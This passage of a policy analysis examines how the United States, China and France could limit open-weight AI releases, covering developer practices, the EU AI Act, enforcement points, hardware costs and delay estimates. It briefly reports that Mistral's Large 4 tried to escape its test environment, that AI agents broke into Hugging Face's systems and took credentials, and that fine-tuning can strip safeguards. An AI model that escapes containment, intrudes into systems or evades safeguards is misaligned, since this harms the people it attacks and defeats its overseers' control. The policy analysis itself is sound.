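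When DeepSeek tests models intended for download, it leaves out the safeguards that protect its online service. This matches the first step of a licence test but does not cover the second, adversarial fine-tuning.

The policy seems weakest at its lowest level. Hackers already favour DeepSeek's cheap models over stronger ones, and a new Flash model that was cheaper but slightly weaker than the best open-weight model could pass at this level. The threshold is relative, so it also rises as other companies release stronger open-weight models. As TechNode describes the policy, DeepSeek could eventually release a model as strong as the best models of 2026 without having to show that it falls short of the company's red lines by any margin.

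At the highest of its three levels, DeepSeek's policy is stricter than anything in Announcement 48, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. But DeepSeek itself sets the red lines, judges the evidence and can change the policy. Officials could build on the policy by keeping the three levels and having someone outside the company check the results.

Alibaba simply withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so nobody can download or customise the full version. It still releases smaller models with open weights. In a headline on 4 December, TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion weights with 3 billion in use at each step. That is far below either numerical threshold in the draft. Alibaba's practice now resembles a frontier-only limit and shares its weakness of leaving small models unrestricted.

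Alibaba also had a commercial reason to close its flagship. The draft controls don't cover online services, so Alibaba can offer a closed Qwen to foreign customers without a licence, and those customers must pay Alibaba or one of its partners. Ding and Anderson present the decision as part of a wider change that followed the government's proposal, but no public evidence shows how much Alibaba was motivated by fear of regulation rather than by revenue.

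Tencent and Moonshot instead released Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson write that recent Chinese models are also better at defence. Hacking and defence skills overlap, because a defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. This makes it hard to know how much offensive ability the companies removed.

Developers can leave material on attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. The experiments on filtered biology data support his caution, because fine-tuning cheaply restored the missing knowledge once an attacker had suitable text. Hacking data is also much easier to obtain than data on pathogens. Tencent and Moonshot may have deterred casual criminals, but filtering would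 probably delay a group able to fine-tune a model by only days or weeks.

Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, which gave defenders time to respond. The warnings could help only with flaws Z.ai had already found.

These measures show that large Chinese developers respond quickly to signals from their government. Officials sent several that autumn. In early November, for example, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, said it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. If Beijing decided that nobody should publish a covered model for six months, the best-known companies would probably obey before the rule had legal force.

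### What would bring Beijing into a shared limit

China's stated terms leave some room for agreement. The Commerce Ministry says it wants AI dialogue with other countries, based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit, to jointly address the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. It also warns that tools for generating malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" (Global Times's translation) if non-state actors obtained them. The Chinese government has thus accepted the basic argument for keeping some capabilities out of public hands, though not yet for keeping weights private.

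An attack on Chinese soil would probably change Beijing's position fastest. The draft mentions attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and officials would find it hard to defend automatic licences if someone had used a Chinese open-weight model against a Chinese city. They could act without a foreign agreement. But their most urgent problem would be copies inside China, which an export catalogue does not cover, so they would probably turn first to the domestic licensing and content rules that AI companies already face. Any agreement with Washington would come later, when Beijing wanted to stop American and French developers from publishing what it had forbidden at home.

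Biology may be the easiest place to start. Amodei suggested in July that Beijing might accept tests for biological weapons risks, and Announcement 48 gives his guess some support. The draft would prohibit the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous through genetic modification or repeated passage from host to host. The ministry says the ban is needed to protect human health and biosecurity. None of the AI entries Akin lists covers models that could teach such techniques. Beijing could add one by extending a principle it has already adopted for laboratory methods, and neither country would have to give up much commercial or military advantage.

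Hacking is harder to restrict because both governments want the ability. According to World Journal, Chinese officials were very concerned that the United States could use Anthropic's closed Mythos model to find software flaws and harm Chinese interests, and officials and security companies agreed that China needed a strong model of its own. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees Chinese models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. A rule that applied only to published weights would not cover Mythos, so it would not address the danger that worries Beijing most.

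For the same reason, identical rules might not look equal in China. If both countries banned the publication of any model above a set level of danger, Anthropic would be unaffected because it publishes no weights, while Moonshot would lose the means of distribution that won its foreign users. Meta would suffer too, but it is only one of several strong American companies, and most of the leading Chinese ones release open weights. Beijing would have more reason to agree if closed American models had to pass the same tests. It could also ask that a model approved in one country be allowed on sale in the other, which would give Chinese developers something in return for waiting.

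Beijing may also want concessions outside AI safety. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), an opinion piece from Hong Kong, describes the catalogue as a source of bargaining power, because China can now restrict technologies in which it leads, just as Washington restricts chips and equipment. If officials think this way, they may offer to limit open weights in exchange for easier access to chips. Amodei and others want tighter chip controls alongside safety tests, so an American government that followed their advice would be asking Beijing to accept both.

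A shared limit must also leave China something to offer poorer countries. The ministry promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, and support for AI in the Global South. Free models that run on local machines are a cheap way to keep that promise. A limit high enough to permit models like the 35-billion-parameter Qwen would barely interfere with those efforts.

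The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing would be a natural place to start, but they would not need a treaty. China's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold already matches California's and the one in the rescinded American rule, and the ministry says it drew on international practice. Each government could adopt its own rule, test its own companies' models and exchange results without handing over any weights. Each could also see whether the other was complying, because a forbidden open release is public, although an anonymous leak would be harder to attribute. Beijing says its catalogue is routine and aimed at no country, so it could tighten the rule after an attack without appearing to give in to American demands.

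Public blame would make this much harder. In July, after senior American officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and spoke of sanctions, the Commerce Ministry replied within days, accusing Washington of "stigmatizing Chinese companies on all manner of groundless pretexts" (translation edited by Sinocism, 2026). An accusation of helping to kill people would be far more serious. Chinese officials could argue, and in some cases might be right, that a foreigner had removed the model's refusals, that a closed American model had done part of the work, or that older tools would have been enough.

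American investigators could reduce this problem by sharing file hashes and conversation logs with Chinese counterparts before publicly naming a model. They would lose some control over the public account, and agencies that had obtained the evidence secretly might refuse to share it. But Beijing is unlikely to tighten its rules in response to a claim it has seen only in the press, especially if the same announcement includes sanctions.

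A developer blamed for an attack may still adopt limits on its models. CrowdStrike tied DeepSeek's models to a large espionage campaign in late October, and DeepSeek published its risk policy in December. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other, but DeepSeek could adopt the policy without conceding anything about the campaign. Sanctions would give a developer less reason to restrain itself. A Chinese developer cut off from American customers and cloud providers would have little left to lose in the United States, and publishing the weights of its strongest models would be one of the few remaining ways to win users elsewhere.

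## Mistral, the French government and European law

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit open-weight releases, people could still download strong models from France. Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, was founded in Paris in 2023 by Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Its main selling point is that customers can run its models themselves. The French government has invested in the company, buys from it and has argued for EU rules that suit it. But France does not decide alone, because EU law already covers Mistral's models and gives the European Commission some power to restrict them.

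### What Mistral sells

A bank that runs Mistral's weights on its own machines keeps control of its data, and neither the developer nor a foreign government can cut off its access to the model. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* explains that Mistral is betting that companies and governments want this control. In November 2026, Mensch told technology executives in California that his "sovereign AI" came with guarantees of business continuity, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026).

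Mistral charges for access through its own servers, for computing capacity and for models tailored to customers. Its newest licence protects some of this income. Mistral (2025) released its previous flagship, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, so any hosting company could sell access to it without paying Mistral. Large 4 has a custom licence, and news.at reports that anyone offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence.

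Mistral has not always published its best model. In February 2024 it launched the first Mistral Large with closed weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. It can also keep its promise to customers without publishing weights, because a bank that fears losing access needs only its own copy. A limit that forbade public release but allowed private delivery under contract would preserve much of what Mistral sells to large customers. Mistral would still lose the outside programmers who adapt its models, and small customers who want to try a model before talking to a salesperson.

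Private copies can leak. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed version of an unpublished Mistral model online. Mensch confirmed the leak, and other people kept and reused the files. An authority that allowed private delivery of a dangerous model would have to require each customer to protect the weights about as well as the developer does.

The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic gave Mistral an example of the danger it warns customers about. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that such restrictions increased demand for European AI outside American export control. But Mistral trains and runs its models on Nvidia chips, as Lautier points out in *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?*, so the US government could still slow the company by restricting its access to them.

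The example is also a stronger argument against an order to withdraw public weights than against a limit on future releases. Withdrawal would break Mistral's promise to its customers. With a limit on future releases, every existing copy would keep working, and customers would wait longer for the next model.

### The French state's stake

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round in 2023. The round raised €105 million, a French record for such a young company. Océane Herrero of Politico investigated Mistral's ties to the state, and mitk.am published her article in translation. Bpifrance's deputy head told her that the bank was aware of the sovereignty issues around AI when it invested.

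President Emmanuel Macron helped more directly. At a Paris event in June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when he told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defence company Thales were among those that expressed interest in the resulting partnership.

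The state is also a customer. In early 2025 the national employment agency signed a strategic partnership with Mistral, and the Ministry of the Armed Forces later signed a contract with the company. When reports of talks between Mistral and Apple appeared in 2025, the French embassy in Washington and the president's office asked the company whether they were true. A parliamentary report in July 2026 proposed that the state hold a "golden share", a special stake that would give it a say over any sale of Mistral. According to Lautier, this was still only a proposal.

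The government's 2026 statements are mostly about independence. In Tokyo on 1 April, Macron called for a coalition of countries that want to be independent of the United States and China, and he praised Mistral's partnership with the Japanese company NTT Data, according to ASCII.jp's *マクロン大統領「AI・量子とスタートアップでの連携強化へ」 Mistral AIのCEO、日仏の協業に期待* (2026). In June, after the American order, he told French technology leaders that Europeans must buy and build European products because the Americans and Chinese favour their own. He called this a "strategy of independence", according to Mediafax's *Emmanuel Macron îi ironizează pe cei care vin în salvarea inteligenței artificiale*.

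Economy Minister Roland Lescure was more guarded about Mistral. On a visit to San Francisco after the June order, he told reporters that Europe would have lost if its AI consisted of Mistral alone, and that it should not depend on a single company. When asked whether the Trump administration might use access to the best models as leverage, he answered only "unpredictability".

These statements support a French or European supplier more clearly than open weights. A closed French model on French servers would also reduce dependence on the United States, and the armed forces can run a private copy of an unpublished model. Publishing weights matters more for France's influence abroad, because free weights are a cheap way to win users in countries that distrust both American and Chinese suppliers.

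### The 2023 negotiations and the AI Act

France's record in Brussels suggests how it would respond to a proposed limit. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every developer of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models.

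Mistral had lobbied for this result. Cédric O, a former digital minister and early Macron supporter, advised the company and argued for lighter rules in Brussels. Some legislators accused him of a conflict of interest. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, said that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest, according to mitk.am. Germany had a similar interest at the time because its start-up Aleph Alpha was building large models, which it has since stopped doing.

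Negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act in December 2023. Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, but France accepted the text in February 2024. The Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It classifies them by training compute and exempts open-source models from some requirements.

| Model | Technical documents for officials and business users | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Risk tests, incident reports and protection against theft |
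|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Other licence, no systemic risk | Required | Required | Not required |
| Systemic risk, any licence | Required | Required | Required |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities and number of users.

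The compromise was easier for France to accept because the threshold was above any French model of the time. Mistral Large 4 may have crossed it. Mistral lists Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model" on its legal pages, but does not classify Large 4 in its documents.

Large 4 probably gets no open-source relief in either case. Commission guidelines from July 2025 deny the relief to models whose licences make users obtain separate commercial permission for particular uses, and Large 4's licence requires this of companies that want to offer the model as a service. Losing the relief means more paperwork for Mistral but does not stop it from publishing the weights, since no part of the Act requires a developer to obtain approval first, even above 10²⁵ FLOP.

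The duty to reduce risk could still become a practical obstacle to releasing a systemic-risk model. A developer that keeps its model closed can cite its classifiers and monitoring, but one that plans to publish the weights must explain what will protect the public once users have removed the model's refusals. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Mistral signed in 2025, commits signatories to send the Commission a report on such risks around the time a model enters the market. Officials can challenge the report, but the developer does not have to wait for their answer before releasing the model.

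### What a recall could mean for published weights

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and fine a developer. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate".

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers. Recalling one means getting it back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If these definitions applied to Large 4, a withdrawal would require Mistral to delete its download page and stop supplying the files. A recall would require it to try to retrieve or disable the copies customers already had.

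Mistral could do more in a recall than the developer of an Apache 2.0 model, because hosting companies need its permission to sell access. It therefore has a list of licensed hosts and may be able to suspend or end their contracts. The model's documentation shows it running on eight graphics processors, according to news.at, so someone without expensive hardware would probably need a host. Ordinary downloaders have signed no such contract, so Mistral could only ask them to comply.

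The fine would also fall on Mistral, not on the downloaders. A developer that ignores a Commission measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for any company with turnover below €500 million. That sum is small compared with the €3 billion Mistral raised in September, although a company that depends on public contracts would have other reasons to comply.

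The Commission's power to restrict a model could do much more than a recall if the Commission used it before the weights were published. Under the Act, offering a model through a developer's own servers counts as putting it on the market. Large 4 was available that way for 23 days before Mistral published the weights. During those days, the Commission could in principle have let the service continue but ordered Mistral not to release the weights, which would have limited release without any new law.

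Nobody appears to have tested this reading in court. The Commission would need evidence about the particular model, and Mistral could object that the power exists to correct breaches and risks, not to create a general licence. Time is also a difficulty, because officials would probably need three to six weeks for the automated tests alone. They would have to start before the preview or persuade the developer to extend it. The notification duty gives them a chance to start early, but only for models above the compute threshold.

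### Large 4 as a delayed release

Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as a public preview and promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen reported a target date of 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days after the target date. The weights for Large 3 had been available from its launch in December 2025.

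Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the outside testers (security experts and government authorities) would receive a version with fewer safety restrictions than the public one. According to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, this version also had extended hacking abilities. Giving testers this access comes close to what the first step of a licence test requires.

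Public accounts of the tests focus on whether the model is useful to defenders. Mistral says it worked with security companies to test how well the model could reproduce and repair software flaws in realistic settings. One of them, Booz Allen, found in an internal test of source code that the model detected as many vulnerabilities as other frontier models. These results don't establish how much the model would help an attacker.

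The governments' role is less clear. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* mentions "state authorities" without naming them. Mistral says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests open and closed models to understand their hacking abilities, but that does not establish that ENISA examined Large 4 before the release. The public accounts do not appear to describe any biology tests or adversarial fine-tuning.

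The model changed during the three weeks because Mistral kept training it. By Mistral's own measurements, the model's refusal rate for malicious hacking requests rose from 95% to 96.6%, so the share it answered fell by about a third, from 5% to 3.4%. Its score on Artificial Analysis's hacking index rose from 50 to 51. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

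Mistral kept training the model after the preview, which weakens the release as a precedent for compulsory delay. Outsiders who tested the preview in early October had not tested the model that Mistral published on the 29th. Mistral had also announced the release date before the tests finished, and it does not appear to have stated publicly any result that would have made it cancel the release. A law that copied this arrangement would have to require developers to freeze the model before testing, or require testers to repeat the important measurements on the final weights.

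The preview had some value for safety because Mistral could see how people used the model and adjust its protections, and defenders could start looking for flaws before attackers had the files. These benefits ended with the release. Mistral warned that people who host the model must supply their own safeguards, which a hospital may do but an attacker has no reason to do.

Now that the weights are public, whoever runs the model must also contain it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it.

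A licensing authority might nevertheless have allowed the release. On Mistral's published chart, two Chinese models scored higher on the hacking index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56. A relative threshold based on that index would have exempted Large 4. However, Large 4 did not trail MiMo on every part of the index. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* gives the preview 82% on reproducing and repairing a real flaw, slightly ahead of MiMo's 79%. On another part, Large 4 scored 16% and MiMo 26%. An authority that looked only at the first result would have been more worried than one that looked at the second.

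### Which limits Paris could accept

A test during the preview would be the easiest limit for the French government to accept. Mistral already gives outsiders early access and waits about three weeks, so a compulsory period of six weeks would delay a release by about three more. INESIA, which the government set up in January 2025 to evaluate AI models, could take part in the tests. It brings together several state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. The government would probably insist that INESIA or the Commission run the tests. If the testers were American, Mistral would have to give a foreign government its unpublished weights or close access to them, which would undermine its selling point of independence.

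The French government would probably resist a six-month delay. Such a delay would have pushed the release of Large 4's weights to April 2027, in a market where Chinese developers release strong models every few weeks. Mistral would have kept improving the model during the delay, so the published version would also have been far behind the one on its own servers. This would have most hurt customers who insisted on running the model themselves, who are the customers Mistral most wants.

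The French government could accept a limit that applies only to frontier models as long as it did not affect Mistral. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would meet that condition for now. If legislators chose 10²⁵, France would have a reason to ask for a higher threshold or an exemption for models weaker than those already public. The exemption would help Mistral while Chinese models stay ahead of its own. It would help less if China also adopted a strict limit, because the public models used for comparison would stop improving while Mistral's continued to improve.

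The French government would almost certainly oppose a complete ban on publishing weights or an attempt to recall existing ones. Either would damage Mistral, in which the state has invested money and political effort, and a recall would confirm the fear that governments can take a customer's model away. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also reports Mistral's objection that defenders need models they can run under their own security policies, because closed models often refuse legitimate work. Germany and Italy might agree. In June 2026 the Commission chose an Italian-German consortium, without Mistral, to build an advanced model on public European supercomputers, so both countries have an interest in the rules for European developers.

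Mistral's position on Chinese models is less predictable. In August it began offering other companies' models to its customers, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so it would lose some business if Europe banned the use of Chinese models. But the ban would also remove its strongest open-weight competitors from the European market.

France cannot block a European limit alone. New EU legislation on AI models would need support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population. France has about 15%. The three countries that resisted together in 2023 have about 47%, so they would need only one more state. The Commission could also use its existing powers under the Act to propose lowering the compute threshold, but the member states or Parliament could veto the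 change.

France could also act before the EU does. EU export law lets a member state require a licence to export technology that has both civil and military uses but is not on the EU's control list, on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. France used this power in 2024 for quantum computers and some chip technology. Making software available electronically outside the EU counts as an export, so the power might cover the public release of weights. It would not cover downloads elsewhere in the EU, and it appears not to have been tested on model weights.

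Macron cannot stand again in the spring of 2027, but a new president may not change this policy much. Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left and Marine Le Pen on the far right both attended VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, in June. Macron mocked rivals who praised start-ups and then wanted to tax their success. Mensch said in November that he had met most of the candidates and expected strong support to continue. None of the main candidates appears to have taken a public position on limiting open weights. Mélenchon's 2022 programme promised wider use of free software in government, and Le Pen's party campaigns on national sovereignty, so both could have reason to defend Mistral.

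An attack in France would put more pressure on whoever was in office. French governments have restricted online services quickly in emergencies. In May 2024 the prime minister blocked TikTok throughout New Caledonia during riots, and France's highest administrative court ruled the measure unlawful almost a year later. If attackers had used a Chinese model, the government could block download sites in the same way and call for strict European rules without hurting a French company. If they had used a Mistral model, ministers would have to restrain a company they had financed and promoted, and whose software the armed forces used. Ministers would be more likely to choose compulsory testing of its next model than a ban, and Mistral would have good commercial reasons to accept.

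## Enforcing a limit and estimating how much delay it buys

Governments that agreed on a release limit would still have to enforce it, and they could not enforce it against every developer. The delay would depend on how well they kept restricted weights from leaking and how soon someone not bound by the limit published a model of similar ability.

Governments enforcing a limit on open-weight models would have no material as easy to control as uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear non-proliferation has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it to some extent only because weapons need enriched uranium. Model weights are files, and copying them costs almost nothing. Governments have more control over the companies that train models, the sites that distribute them and the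 machines that run them than over the files themselves.

### Where officials can act

As Khawam argued, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For a limit on future releases, the best chokepoint is the developer before it publishes, when one company holds the weights and officials know its directors and address. The law can require advance notice of a release and punish the company for ignoring an order. It should also require the company to protect the weights, because a leak or theft caused by carelessness could also defeat the limit.

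A government has less power over a foreign developer, but it can threaten to cut the developer off from its suppliers. Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods or technology to anyone on the US Entity List. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list to protect investment in American models. Such a threat works only until the developer publishes the model. A penalty imposed afterwards may discourage the next release, but the files already published stay public.

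Governments could also enforce a limit through hosting sites. Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026, is an American company, and Alibaba runs ModelScope in China. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell its best chips in some countries, so it would have a strong reason to follow a US government order, even though it signed the July letter against restrictions. The Chinese government has similar power over Alibaba. If both governments took part, the two sites could hold any upload above a certain size until the uploader showed the authority's approval. Software can count the weights in a file, and few people upload models with hundreds of billions of weights. The sites could not review small models the same way, because hobbyists upload thousands of them.

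A site that stored unreleased weights would attract thieves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into the company's systems that July, took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. Developers should therefore keep unreleased weights on their own servers until release is approved.

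A government could allow publication but require sites to check the identity of everyone who downloads a covered model. An article in Just Security objects that such checks would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. A terrorist with no criminal record would probably pass the check.

Cloud companies can help most while a developer is training a model. At the speeds assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 4,000 of them for one to two and a half months. Few customers place orders that large, so a law could require cloud companies to report them. It is unclear whether the US government could do this under existing export law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted after the June order that if the Commerce Department can regulate remote access, its authority could extend to a wide range of activity that export controls had not historically covered.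 Developers with their own data centres would have to report their training runs themselves.

Chip supply affects how fast developers can train models, whether or not they release the weights. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argued that chip export controls cannot prevent someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to reduce the number of companies that can build the huge clusters used to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still built competitive open-weight models by using its chips efficiently. Chinese developers may also come to need fewer American chips. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Beijing Wants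 to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* mentions reports that a Chinese developer trained a strong model released in June on Chinese-made chips.

The United States has also used its control over chips to claim authority over foreign models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that under the rescinded 2025 rule, American export controls applied to the weights of an advanced model trained on American-controlled hardware unless the developer published them. This exemption gave foreign developers a reason to publish. A new rule without it would discourage them from publishing, and Mistral, which trains on Nvidia chips, might need an American licence to release its own model. France would probably take this as proof that it depends too heavily on the United States. The rule would also not cover a Chinese developer using Chinese chips.

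### Detecting a breach

The authority would rarely miss a breach by a known developer. Companies publish weights to win users, so they announce their releases, and outsiders start testing the files within hours. But unless the limit depends only on size, the authority will need time to test whether the limit covers the model, and people will keep downloading the weights in the meantime. The authority should therefore be able to suspend a download page before it finishes testing.

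An anonymous leak is harder to trace. Investigators can compare the leaked model's structure and answers with those of known models, but this may identify only the model, not the person who posted it. A developer can make tracing easier by giving each customer a copy with slightly different weights, so that investigators can match a leaked copy to one customer. Compression or further training may obscure these differences. The companies behind the July letter published by Microsoft (2026) conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace.

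If a thief uses stolen weights privately and never posts them, the developer may never learn of the theft. The best chance to catch it is while the files are being copied out, because they are so large. Copying 525 GB at 100 megabits per second takes nearly 12 hours, so a developer that caps how fast data can leave its most sensitive servers has some time to notice.

Even a small risk of leaks adds up when many companies hold covered weights. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak is about 40% over a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 54% over 18 months. Nobody knows the real rate, but a limit that must last for years needs better security than one that must last a few months.

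### The hardware needed to run a model

If weights do leak, or a foreign developer publishes them, officials might still try to control the machines that run them. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, a common level of compression, it needs:

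1.05 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 × 10⁹ bytes, or 525 GB

That is far more than one AI chip can hold. A server with eight chips of 80 GB each has 640 GB, which leaves 115 GB for the text the model is working on. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so most people would rent one from a cloud company, which would have their names and payment details.

The company renting out the servers might not know which model a customer was running. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent the same servers, and the company would have to inspect a customer's files and recognise altered copies to find a banned model. Criminals can also rent servers through stolen accounts or in a country without the rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that users can host the leading Chinese models anywhere in the world.

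People can also run large models without renting hardware. According to Forkast, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up 372 GB at 4 bits each. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that the model runs on four "sparks", apparently the DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but four of these machines have 512 GB between them, enough to hold the weights. At their launch price of about $4,000 each, they would cost about $16,000. The table gives the same calculation for other models, leaving some memory free for the text in use.

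| Model | Total weights | Memory at 4 bits | Desktop machines with 128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 5 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 12 |

These desktop machines are slow. Large 4 uses about 50 billion weights for each token it writes, so a machine must read about 25 GB from memory each time. A DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, so five of them working in turn could write at most about 11 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, and would be enough for someone who wanted advice on making a bomb, but it would be too slow for a hacking campaign like Vapor Panda's against more than 200 organisations, which would need many copies of a model working at once. Control through cloud companies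 could therefore limit the scale of attacks that need a lot of computing, but would do much less to stop a plotter who needs only a few good answers.

Small distilled models escape this control. Muse Glimmer needs about 15 GB and fits on a single gaming graphics card, so its user doesn't need a cloud company. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once strong models run on local hardware, authorities can no longer detect their misuse for weapons of mass destruction. That is largely right for small models but overstated for the largest, which most people still rent machines to use. Small models also gain the large models' abilities over time. Toner estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

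### How cheaper training erodes the limit

Small models improve partly because developers learn to get the same result from less training. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a result that now takes *C* FLOP will come within reach of a smaller budget *B* after ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln *g* years. For a result that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and a budget of 10²⁵:

- if efficiency grows 3 times a year, ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years
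- if it grows 6 times a year, ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A limit set at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore delay such a result by at most one to two years, unless the authority also tested models below the threshold. The rate of efficiency growth is uncertain. A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs for a given result halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Under the study's range of 5 to 14 months, the tenfold saving would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

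Chinese developers would get under the threshold sooner because their largest training runs used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they need to cut their compute by half rather than by nine tenths. That takes about eight months at the slower growth rate above and five at the faster one. A threshold of 10²⁴ would delay them by 1.7 to 2.7 years but would also cover far more harmless models.

Many companies could afford to match them. At the same chip speeds as before, a final training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 5.6 and 14 million chip-hours, or between $17 million and $42 million if a chip rents for $3 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a great deal to the cost, and a new company would also need people who know how to train such a model.

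### The delay from four coalitions

Even without a law, open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to eight months. A limit adds only the extra time before someone can download a model of the same ability. If the limit stops every covered release in the participating countries and nobody leaks the weights, that extra time is how far the best developer still free to publish lags behind the best one that would have published without the limit.

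If the United States acted alone, the delay would be close to zero and most users would hardly notice, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, and that Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Meta might occasionally have released a strong model first, so the delay could sometimes reach a month or two.

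Washington could gain more time by tightening chip controls alongside the limit. If the controls halved the compute available to Chinese developers and nothing else changed, the efficiency formula suggests a delay of five to eight months. But developers would keep the chips they already had, and the controls would slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open weights have spread innovation around the world.

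Adding the European Union would barely change the result. Mistral Large 4 is weaker overall than the best Chinese models, so preventing its release would not have made the strongest public models any less capable. European membership would become valuable only if China joined too.

If the United States and China joined without Europe, Mistral would be the strongest known developer still free to release model weights. It released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, and the model scores about as well overall as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had tested by May. Mistral therefore seems to trail the Chinese developers by about five months. The gap is smaller on hacking, so this coalition might delay dangerous hacking ability by only a month or two. Mistral could catch up faster if customers and programmers moved to its models, although it would lose the chance to learn from new Chinese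 ones.

Even with all three in the coalition, companies elsewhere could still publish. Japan's Sakana and the Abu Dhabi institute behind the Falcon models both have experience, but there is no good measure of how quickly they could match the Chinese leaders. Developers inside the coalition could also train legally below the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, Chinese developers could match their present models within it in five to eight months. Matching a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 15 to 25 months from when the closed model appeared. Without the limit it would have taken about six months, so the limit adds a delay of 9 to 19 months.

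| Coalition | Strongest developers still free to publish | Likely extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chinese companies | 0 to 2 months |
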